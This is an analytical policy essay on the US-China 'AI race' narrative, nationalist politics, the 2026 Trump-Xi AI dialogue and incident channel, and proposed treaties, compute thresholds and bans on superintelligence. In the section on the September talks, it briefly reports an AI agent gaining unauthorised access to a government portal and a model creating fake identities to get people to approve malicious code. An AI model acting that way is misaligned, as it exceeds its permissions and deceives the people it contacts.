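Fear of losing an AI race to China took hold in Washington in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces what followed, drawing on *When the Chips Are Down*, a 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors that attributes much of the spread of the race narrative to technology firms. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars in public money to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

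Officials and researchers played a larger part in the next step. In 2021, a national commission on AI, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and including many industry insiders, warned that the United States was unprepared for Chinese competition. It recommended a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. In October 2022, Joe Biden's administration restricted China's access to advanced chips. One of the people behind the controls, Jason Matheny, had worked for the commission and had earlier studied threats to human survival at Oxford. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how an early concern about anyone misusing advanced AI became a concern about China in particular.

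After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, more of Biden's officials came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to have it would keep a lasting advantage. According to Axios reporters quoted in Transformer, senior officials said privately that they had calculated every move to stop China from winning. The same administration also supported international institutions while treating AI as a race, and sponsored the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI.

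Members of Congress from both parties shared this outlook. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses the Senate's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI oversight and finds a recurring "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies are doing necessary work by building technology that promotes the country's values and interests. Chris Coons, a Democrat, suggested that AI with American values could help prevent the spread of the "Chinese system". *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) describes similar support from both parties at a hearing in June 2026.

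### What companies asked for

Companies used the race to argue for many different policies. Most of the examples below come from Transformer. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, adds one from 2019, when Sheryl Sandberg, then a senior executive at Facebook, answered complaints about the size of American technology companies by pointing to the size of Chinese ones.

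| Company or investor | Period | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, now Meta | 2018–2019 | Fewer restrictions on facial recognition and less pressure to break up large companies |
| Palantir and Scale AI | Early 2020s | More military spending on AI |
| Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm | 2024 | Defeat of a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models |
| Anthropic | From 2024 | Tighter controls on chip exports to China |
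| OpenAI | 2025 | Faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI and fewer copyright limits on training data |
| Nvidia | From 2025 | Looser controls on chip exports to China |

OpenAI's comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every proposal. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) shows that Anthropic and Google also framed their comments around international competition. Werner (2024) had already noticed this change in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*. AI companies had once emphasised benefits for all humanity, but within about two years they and their investors were describing a contest between nations. Werner thought this was practically the only way left to win bipartisan support for large public investments.

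That explanation also limits how much blame the companies deserve. Samm Sacks, a China specialist, told Transformer that people in Washington can get anything done by attaching the word "China" to it. Companies were therefore appealing to a fear that many officials already had. In a review of writing on the "AI Cold War", He and Heeks find that the idea was driven mainly by state officials and policy commentators treating AI as a national security matter. They report commercial interest as one of several critics' objections. Lobbying records can show that a company used the argument and later won a contract, but they can't show what the government would have done without it.

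Some people who worry about AI safety also have financial ties to the research organisations that shaped Biden's policy. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded two of them. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.

Anthropic and Nvidia, both in the table, disagree about whether selling advanced chips to China helps the United States in the AI race. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that such sales were "mortgaging our future as a country", according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). Nvidia replied that America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

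The disagreement depends partly on what counts as winning the race. If the winner is the first country to build AGI, denying China chips makes sense. But Sriram Krishnan, one of Trump's AI advisers, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. R Street Institute's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* makes a similar case for exports. A government that holds this view has less reason to fear a Chinese breakthrough but also less reason to sign a treaty against one.

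Some promoters describe the race as a struggle between civilisations. In *Yellow Techno-Peril* (2024), Kerry McInerney, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues that such language combines the idea of a "clash of civilisations" with much older racist fears of Asia as a threat to the West. *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense* (Povolny, 2025) reports that this rhetoric spread after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Soon after the release, a senior Palantir executive told financial analysts, "we are at war with China."

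Rhetoric about rival civilisations could make agreement harder than ordinary rivalry does. China could ease a rival's fears about its conduct by opening a data centre to inspectors, but it could do nothing to reassure someone who objected to its civilisation. However, studies of rhetoric don't show how many officials think this way, and the chip controls are easy to explain without such beliefs.

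### How real the race is

Bill Drexel of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, replies to the sceptics in detail in *Promethean Rivalry*. He argues that the competition is already under way and that both governments see AI as potentially decisive in war. He thinks China's weak safety culture is the greatest source of catastrophic risk and that Beijing has shown little willingness to cooperate. If the two countries were evenly matched, he expects they would lower each other's standards. He therefore wants the United States to extend its lead as far as possible, while continuing some diplomacy on military AI and, more discreetly, on safety.

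China's best AI models are only months behind the American ones, but it is unclear whether China is racing to build AGI or superintelligence. Transformer points out that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, mentions neither. Its priorities are to spread AI through the economy and to cope with an ageing population. In its March 2026 five-year plan, the government promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI, and it has not gathered the country's computing power into one large project. An article in The Wire China also concludes that China is not racing to AGI and wants to cooperate on risks.

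Chinese companies have spent far less than American ones on AGI, but they also have less money and fewer advanced chips. Zhipu AI raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Chinese companies' low spending may therefore reflect limited resources more than a lack of interest, and several of their chief executives have said they hope to build AGI. A government could also change its plans quickly if a cheaper way to build AGI appeared.

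Ordinary military and economic competition would be enough to make the United States and China each want better models than the other, so Drexel's case doesn't depend on a secret Chinese AGI programme. But cutting safety rules is much easier to justify for those who believe that the first country to reach AGI will dominate the world permanently. A passage in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the existing race to AGI as mostly one among American companies. If that is right, American law could slow it considerably without an agreement with China.

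### The view from China

Chinese military writers also describe a race, with the United States in the lead. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* examines 140 Chinese articles on military AI from 1988 to 2022. Interest was minimal until 2015, then grew quickly in response to the American "Third Offset" strategy, which aimed to keep a military lead through new technology, and to the 2016 victory of Google DeepMind's AlphaGo over one of the world's best Go players. Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defence University warned that a country that fell behind in this technology might never catch up, because war might not leave it enough time.

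The White House published two reports on AI strategy in 2016, and many Chinese strategists took them as a sign that AI had become an American national priority. China partly modelled its 2017 plan on these reports, and the plan closely resembled them. It then alarmed Washington and started American fear of China's ambitions.

These articles were written mostly by military officers, defence engineers and academics who work on military AI, so the writers were likely to favour more of it. Since the articles were openly available and stop in 2022, they are poor evidence of what Chinese leaders think now. But they show that the anxiety is mutual, and that most of the writers were more concerned with China catching up with the United States than overtaking it.

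American nationalism can also weaken the people in China who favour restraint. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. At a meeting in Shanghai that month, a Chinese participant told Sacks, the China specialist, that this sentence made it very hard to argue for safety rules in China. This is one person's account, but in a stag hunt such a signal could be enough to start a race.

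### The split on the American right

Trump leads the American nationalists who want the United States to dominate AI with few rules. Rendall and colleagues quote his slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" On 14 September 2026, he called the idea that AI would take over the world a "HOAX" and said AI and data centres were a greater source of economic growth than oil or the internet. He added that Xi had promised not to obstruct AI. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, also warned against stifling American innovation. Senator Ted Cruz had argued a year earlier that beating China should come before regulation.

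Trump mocked industry leaders in a post for requesting regulation that could ruin them. CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon talk* reports that several heads of AI companies were by then calling for a slowdown, while he wanted acceleration. Companies that helped spread the idea of a national AI race therefore no longer control how politicians use it.

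Other nationalists see AI as a threat to the people they want the nation to protect. Steve Bannon, a former White House adviser to Trump, says citizens must not become "supplicants to the oligarchs" who own the technology. In October 2025, he signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports building it. Religious leaders and scientists also signed the statement, which did not specify whether governments should impose the ban separately or by treaty.

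Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, emphasises workers and children. He and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a federal programme to assess and monitor advanced AI systems. In September 2026 they pressed for a vote on it, arguing that recent break-ins by groups of AI agents had removed any doubt about the danger and that industry evaluations were not enough. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, told state agencies in March 2026 to work with the Future of Life Institute, which had published Bressler's essay against nationalism ten years earlier. The plan was to train crisis counsellors and create a form for reporting harm from AI companions.

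None of these measures involves a foreign government. Bannon and Hawley have been openly hostile to closer technological ties with China, which is clear from comparing their positions with those of Trump and Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent senator.

| Politician | Limits at home | Dealings with China |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | Opposes strong regulation | Publicly stresses winning, though his government has held talks |
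| Hawley | Wants federal evaluation of advanced systems | Proposed a law in January 2025 to cut AI trade and research ties |
| Bannon | Wants tougher restrictions and signed the call for a ban on superintelligence | Wants to "quarantine" American AI from the Communist Party |
| Sanders | Wants to ban the development of superintelligence | Wants a treaty to pause advanced AI |

Bannon and Sanders both spoke at a Future of Life Institute event in Washington on 15 September 2026. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reports that both attacked the power of technology companies and demanded more human control. Sanders then urged Trump to negotiate with Xi, while Bannon demanded that the United States stop chips and other AI technology from reaching China before regulating at home. *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (Javaid and Huo, 2026) also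 reports that their proposals differed widely.

The parties divided much more clearly over an agreement with China. A week later, 17 senators wrote to Trump asking him to seek a formal agreement with Xi on the development, testing and use of the most advanced models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. They also asked him to consider a mutual pause. All 17 were Democrats, as IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reports. Republicans may have stayed away partly because the letter came from the other party six weeks before an election. Several Republicans were sponsoring AI safety bills with Democrats at the time, so their absence doesn't mean they were indifferent to the danger.

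Trump doesn't fit into either camp. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that the two governments had just held their first AI dialogue even as Trump rejected guardrails in public. Fear of AI may therefore not predict which nationalists will talk to Beijing.

### Nationalist governments in Europe

Two European nationalist parties that have governed were more willing to accept common rules. Giorgia Meloni, Italy's prime minister and leader of the Brothers of Italy, told the UN General Assembly in September 2023 that AI must not become a zone without rules and that the world needed global governance mechanisms for it. In 2024, she invited Pope Francis to discuss AI with the leaders of the G7. Her language about human dignity and work resembles that of the American nationalists who want restraint, but she used it to argue for international rules.

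Her government's conduct was more mixed. In late 2023, Italy joined France and Germany in asking the EU to rely on codes of conduct for large general-purpose models instead of stricter law. It later endorsed the AI Act, and in 2025 the Italian parliament added national rules that punish harmful deepfakes with up to five years in prison and require parental consent for children under 14 to use AI. The government abstained on the Pandemic Agreement over sovereignty concerns. Italy has no AI company comparable to the leading American ones, so it had less to lose from common AI rules.

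Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, is an example of a nationalist party whose acceptance of AI rules later weakened. In March 2025, a year after Hungary endorsed the AI Act, its parliament passed a law that let police use facial recognition to identify people at banned gatherings, including Budapest's Pride march. Critics argued that this broke the Act's limits on biometric surveillance. Orbán's government had little objection to EU rules on what companies could sell, but it resisted rules that limited its power over its own citizens. An AI treaty that restricted military or police systems would provoke the same objection.

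### Limits at home and limits agreed with foreigners

Nationalists who want to restrain American AI have to decide what to do about China, because the United States could otherwise end up as the only careful state in the race. Bannon's quarantine is meant to avoid this outcome without trusting Beijing. If export controls held China back, the United States could slow down with less risk of falling behind.

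The race models give this idea some support, since a larger lead can make the winner safer, but the lead is hard to keep. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that American controls raised the cost of AI development in China, but Chinese companies adapted with better software, models that need less computing power, and chips that complied with the export rules. The gap between the two countries' best models shrank while the controls were in force. A stricter quarantine might work better, but it would give China more reason to build its own chips and would end many contacts through which researchers share safety methods.

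A country can in principle restrict a rival's access to technology and still make agreements with it. The United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War, even while negotiating the nuclear test ban. Ronald Reagan, a firm anti-communist, signed a treaty in 1987 that eliminated a class of missiles and allowed Soviet inspectors onto American sites. Some conservatives condemned it, but the Senate approved it 93 to 5.

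An AI treaty would need similar support, because neither party has held two-thirds of the Senate since the 1960s. Republicans who already accept that AI is dangerous would probably be easier to persuade than those who think the danger is a hoax. To win them over, a president might have to keep the chip controls and present inspections as a way to catch China cheating. Beijing would then have to accept limits on its AI while the United States continued to deny it chips. That is a much harder bargain than the one offered to the Soviet Union, which already had its own missiles.

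## United States–China talks on AI in 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November 2026. They agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, which are both minimal forms of shared governance. A treaty that limited AI in both countries while Washington kept its chip controls would go far beyond anything the two governments discussed. The talks still help show what nationalism prevents, because Trump agreed to them while rejecting global regulation of AI.

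### Beijing in May

Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May was the first by an American president since 2017. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the results covers 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases, and two new bodies to manage trade and investment, but it does not mention AI.

Observers disagreed about what the visit meant for AI. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, judged that it had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic strategic dialogue, and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, found few major new deals and expected later meetings to limit risks without resolving the core conflicts. On AI, the American text supports Heritage's view, although the visit led to the September summit, where AI was on the agenda.

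The friendly tone in Beijing contrasted with other US actions toward China. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports US sanctions on three Chinese firms whose satellite images had helped Iran strike US forces. It also describes a memo in which Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies.

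### The calls for restraint in September

By September, AI had become much harder to leave out of the talks between the United States and China. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had publicly resigned, accusing AI companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Anthropic's Dario Amodei then called for stricter regulation of the most advanced AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) also describes two incidents that caused alarm over the summer. In June, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. In August, it emerged that an Anthropic model had created fake identities and contacted real people to get them to approve malicious code.

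Amodei argued that regulation would require cooperation between the United States and China, but he also wanted to stop China from becoming the dominant AI power. Both governments initially rejected restricting AI development. Trump called fears about human survival a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media dismissed Amodei's warnings as fearmongering that would benefit the United States. Amodei's remarks about Chinese dominance gave Beijing some grounds for suspicion, but the two accusations contradict each other and show how easily each side can mistake proposed mutual restraint for a trick.

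The two governments were nevertheless in contact about AI. Beijing confirmed this on 7 September, according to China.com.cn's *中美将举行人工智能对话？* (2026), a week before Trump called the danger a hoax and two weeks before Democratic senators urged him to negotiate. Neither the senators' letter nor the reaction to Trump's post can therefore have started the talks.

The negotiators were mainly economic officials. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on creating an incident channel when he met Chinese officials the weekend before the summit. China's Commerce Ministry announced that the two governments had held their first dialogue on AI during the eighth round of their trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Joe Biden's officials had already discussed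 the risks of AI with Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024, so the dialogue was the first only within the trade consultations.

### One agreement in two vocabularies

Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*). The White House published a list of results late on the last evening, and the Chinese government published its own the next day. The AI commitments in the two lists are nearly the same.

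| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed to establish it |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

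Trump calls AI in general "super intelligence" because he dislikes the word "AI", so the dialogue's title does not mean that the two governments are negotiating about superintelligence in the usual sense. Berkowitz reports that the White House announced that both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text does not use it.

The difference in names is probably harmless as long as officials understand each other, but it could cause trouble if they disagree about what the channel covers. Taken literally, an "AI incident" could be a self-driving car crash, while an "SI incident" would involve only the most advanced systems. Neither government has published a definition that rules out either reading.

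Chinese officials and state media were more enthusiastic about the dialogue than Trump was. Xi told Trump that the two countries could "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI". Beijing later called the dialogue an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). A commentary on a state-run site, China Economic Net's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), proposed using it to improve safety assessments, discuss limits on how people use AI, and help build global rules. The commentary also criticised technology and trade barriers, so Beijing may also want to use the dialogue to complain about chip controls. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and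 competition* (2026).

### What the incident channel still lacks

Some commentators compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Its usefulness is hard to judge because the published texts do not explain when either government would have to use it. Berkowitz points out that it is unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would have to tell the other. By mid-November, Bessent had said only that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

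The OpenAI agent entered an Australian system over the summer, so the United States might have had no duty to tell China. If a similar agent entered a Chinese hospital's network, a warning would be much more urgent, because Chinese officials might mistake the intrusion for an American attack. But American officials could send a warning only if the company had noticed the problem and told them. A channel between governments therefore depends on domestic rules that require companies to report incidents, and the September texts do not mention such rules.

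Bessent's description also covers only warnings about a country's own models. If American investigators traced a wave of cyberattacks to a Chinese model that anyone can download, they would want to ask Beijing whether it knew who was responsible. Beijing might not know, and the published texts do not oblige either side to answer questions or help an investigation.

"Prompt" could mean minutes or days. A slow reply would be of little use against software that copies itself between networks, but officials facing a very short deadline would have to send warnings before they understood what had happened. The other government also has to answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, Beijing declined a call from the American defence secretary, although the two militaries had lines of communication for such occasions.

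It was also unclear who was in charge on the Chinese side. On 8 October, a journalist asked Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. According to Beijing Daily, Mao suggested asking the department responsible but did not name it. The Commerce Ministry may be in charge, since it announced the September exchange, but trade officials would need help from technical and security agencies to handle an emergency.

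In New York on 10 November, Bessent described the dialogue in more detail. He expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in control. If they later agreed on common tests, they would reach the second rung of shared governance. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that, for now, the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

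On 17 November, EconoTimes still described the November exchange as "due". By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that it had taken place. Officials may have met without publicity, or the two governments may have counted the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange. Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue.

### Shenzhen: guardrails and chip controls in the same week

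On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The measures also covered data centres outside China where Chinese companies can rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The United States had just signed a pact on AI supply chains with nine allies.

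The meeting was friendly. Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Trump told Xi they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". They talked for about an hour, with energy supplies, Iran and American farm exports also on the agenda.

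Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). But Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said, without giving details, that the two leaders had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails". The Chinese account contained only the general principle that AI should always be under human control.

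These positions are compatible if Trump objects mainly to an international body that could overrule the United States, since joint guardrails would leave each government in charge of its own companies. But his complaint that regulation hampers innovation applies equally to rules agreed with China. He could avoid that contradiction by limiting the guardrails to how governments and criminals use AI, leaving companies free to develop it. The guardrails would then do little about the risk that a company loses control of a system it is building.

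The next day, Bessent gave an example of a limit on AI use, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks contained such an agreement.

Bessent's own descriptions of the commitment, which AsiaOne quotes, also vary. He first spoke of "any military decisions", then of "major military actions", and finally of not launching a "major military operation" without a human. If an officer ordered an attack and a group of drones then chose its own targets, that would break the first version but might comply with the last. In November 2024, Biden and Xi publicly affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. A commitment covering all military decisions would go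 much further, but an unwritten one gives each government room to interpret it.

Bessent saw no conflict between this understanding and competition. He said American laboratories had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A government can consistently want both, as the United States did in the Cold War, but the chip controls give Beijing less reason to accept a cap on computing power.

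American politics may also have influenced the timing of the controls. Jensen Huang had just resigned as Nvidia's chief executive amid spying allegations that Beijing called groundless. After the scandal broke, Bessent spoke of differences between his department and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions, but he later played them down. If officials in Washington were competing to look firm, the controls are weaker evidence that Trump had decided against a wider deal.

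### Why the two governments are talking

Trade bargaining best explains the form of the talks. Bessent is the leading American negotiator on AI, and an exchange in September took place within the trade consultations. Beijing Review's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) reported the results as a single package, which included tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction. The leaders also extended their trade truce by two months. A government that wanted tariff relief would have had good reason to grant a request about AI that required it to give up almost nothing.

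It is less clear what either side gave up for the AI commitments. If there was a bargain, it does not seem to have included better access to chips, which China might have been expected to ask for. The United States tightened its chip controls between the second and third summits, and Bessent says that Chinese companies have ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chips they can buy with a licence, as China tries to build its own.

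Fear of AI fits the timing better. The American account of the May summit left AI out, several alarming incidents followed, and by September both governments wanted a way to warn each other. Trump's public statements count against this explanation, but officials such as Bessent may have been more afraid than he was. The timing may also just reflect the schedule, since the leaders had agreed in May to meet again in the autumn and officials may have needed four months to prepare something on AI.

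The friendship between Trump and Xi probably made the meetings easier, but it can't alone explain why AI appeared in the results only in September, because the two were already friendly in May. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make stability less dependent on the two leaders (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). The dialogue and the channel would serve that purpose only if officials keep using them when the leaders are not about to meet.

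Experiments suggest that voters punish hawks less than doves for conciliation, but Trump has hardly tested his reputation as a hawk because he has conceded very little on AI. Biden, who was less hostile to international institutions, also held AI talks with China and obtained a statement about nuclear weapons. When Trump did make a real concession, by allowing H200 sales in December 2025, critics still accused him of selling out. A hawk's advantage would matter much more for a treaty that restricted American laboratories.

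The talks could also be mostly for show. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) describes Xi's visit to Washington as "marked more by pomp than substance", and the public knows very little about how the channel would work. By comparison, the agreement that created the Moscow hotline in June 1963 specified the cable route and the equipment, and the line was working ten weeks later. Governments often keep security arrangements secret and may find it easier to start with a loose promise, so the vagueness doesn't prove insincerity. But a leader who wanted credit for managing AI without accepting any limits would have agreed to much the same things.

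These explanations overlap, and more than one is probably right. They do lead to different expectations about what happens next.

| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Personal diplomacy | The talks stop after Trump and Xi quarrel or one of them leaves office, although trade relations and the dangers of AI have not changed |
| A hawk's freedom to deal | Republicans accept limits on American companies from Trump that they opposed when Democrats proposed them |
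| Fear of AI | The governments add duties or share more information after a serious incident, even during a trade dispute |
| Trade bargaining | AI meetings stop when tariff talks fail, or one side offers AI commitments in return for trade concessions |
| Show without substance | Nobody takes responsibility for the channel, and neither government uses it after an incident that clearly qualifies |

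A serious AI incident during a trade dispute would be an especially good test of whether fear or trade is the main motive for the talks, because the two governments would be expected to keep talking only if it is fear. Chances to observe this may come soon. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expect the chip controls, the unfinished tariff deal and changes in Washington politics to strain relations. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

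Outsiders may not be able to tell whether the channel is working, because a successful warning could prevent a crisis that the public never hears about. But the governments could provide some evidence without revealing secrets by naming the offices responsible, announcing a test of the line, or publishing a definition of a serious incident. Bessent's account of the military agreement would also be easy to confirm if both governments put the same sentence in writing.

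## Proposed institutions and the political conditions each assumes

The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on does not limit what either country can build. Some researchers and campaigners want such limits, while others hope to give rivals less reason to race. Five proposals cover most of the range: a worldwide ban on superintelligence, a treaty with inspectors, a joint international project, foreign shareholding in private AI companies, and restraint based on threats or agreed warning signs. Nearly all depend on governments being able to see what their rivals are doing.

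### What inspectors could check

Advanced chips are the easiest thing to track. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, explains in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the best ones, using ASML's machines and mostly Nvidia's designs. If these companies reported every sale, an agency could keep a register of who owned the chips. The register would miss smuggled chips and, unless China opened its factories to inspection, the chips China makes for itself.

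The Federation of American Scientists mapped the construction of a large data centre in the United Arab Emirates from freely available satellite images. But such images can't show whether the chips inside are training a new model.

Many proposals therefore regulate any model whose training uses more than a set number of arithmetic operations. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares the thresholds in several laws and draft treaties, including proposals by Miotti and Akash Wasil, by Tolga Bilge, by a team under Robert Trager and by the campaign group PauseAI. The threshold determines how intrusive inspection has to be. The figures in the last column assume that one Nvidia H100 chip performs very roughly 10²¹ useful operations in a month of training.

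| Proposal or law | Threshold (operations) | H100 chips needed to reach it in a month |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ | 1 |
| Bilge | 10²³ | 100 |
| Trager's team | 10²⁴ | 1,000 |
| PauseAI; EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | 10,000 |
| Biden's 2023 executive order | 10²⁶ | 100,000 |

Inspectors could watch every site with 100,000 advanced chips, but not every office with a single chip. The thresholds would also have to fall as methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given model fell by two-thirds each year, a model that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 370 in three years. Miotti expects monitoring could become impossible within a few years. Developers can also split training between data centres, or improve a finished model by letting it reason for longer, which a limit on training would not cover.

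These checks differ in how much they reveal. A chip register would show rivals how much computing power a country has, which they can partly estimate already. Auditors who use a finished model as a customer would learn little more than a customer does. More thorough tests require access to the weights, which a rival could copy. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal for a "verified slowdown" in which companies would be open about "everything but the model weights". That would protect the model but give rivals the methods for making one. China already objects to exposing its training processes.

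No system would catch every violation. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned its true size from defectors. The convention had no inspectors, and large data centres are easier to find than biological laboratories, but the Soviet case becomes a closer parallel as AI training needs fewer chips and is easier to hide.

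### A ban on superintelligence

Under Miotti's proposed treaty, each country would forbid developing superintelligence at home. Members would use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against outsiders who tried to build it. Miotti argues that engineers do not understand the systems they train, that nobody could control one far more capable than humans, and that no country therefore has an interest in building it.

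The Future of Life Institute proposes a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning a ban that could later be lifted, in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). Before lifting it, somebody would have to judge whether superintelligence was safe enough and had enough public support. If American scientists thought a design was safe and Chinese scientists did not, one government would have to give way or the moratorium would collapse. A temporary ban might therefore need a stronger common authority than a permanent one.

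The United States, China, and the countries that supply chips and chipmaking machines would have to agree first. Nearly every other country would have to agree later, as training became cheaper.

A ban on superintelligence has some attractions for a nationalist government. It forbids something that no country yet has, applies equally to rivals and leaves ordinary AI under national control. Transformer's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* argues for one on national security grounds, warning that governments could lose control of military systems that contain AI. But nationalists who fear AI, such as Steve Bannon, would have to accept a deal with a rival they distrust.

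A government's view of superintelligence affects whether it sees a ban as in its own interest. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* distinguishes experts who expect the first country to build superintelligence to dominate the others, those who expect humanity to lose control of it, and those who expect AI to replace much human work without overturning the world order. Miotti's claim that no country has an interest in superintelligence follows only from the second view. A leader who holds the first view has a reason to cheat, and one who holds the third would see a ban as giving up growth to avoid an imaginary danger. Supporters can reply that a ban is in a government's interest as long as it doubts that it would both win the race and keep control of what it built.

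A ban also needs a threshold that inspectors can recognise before anyone crosses it. Bilge would prohibit training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, but companies have already trained models with more than that. A treaty would have to either require companies to withdraw those models or set a higher threshold, which might take effect too late.

Support for a ban on superintelligent AI is growing outside the two governments that matter most. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports on bills in the United States and Britain. More than 70 British MPs and peers asked the Labour prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the British bill, but the government said a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Some conservatives also oppose a ban, and Townhall's *It Wouldn’t Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*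 (2026) recommends regulation and better security instead.

### A treaty with inspectors

Scholefield and colleagues would let companies train models above a threshold only under close supervision. Auditors would test each model for dangerous abilities, check whether thieves could steal it, and review how the company manages risk. The risk management review could resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency's visits to nuclear plants, where staff read documents and interview workers about safety. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause if the risk was too high.

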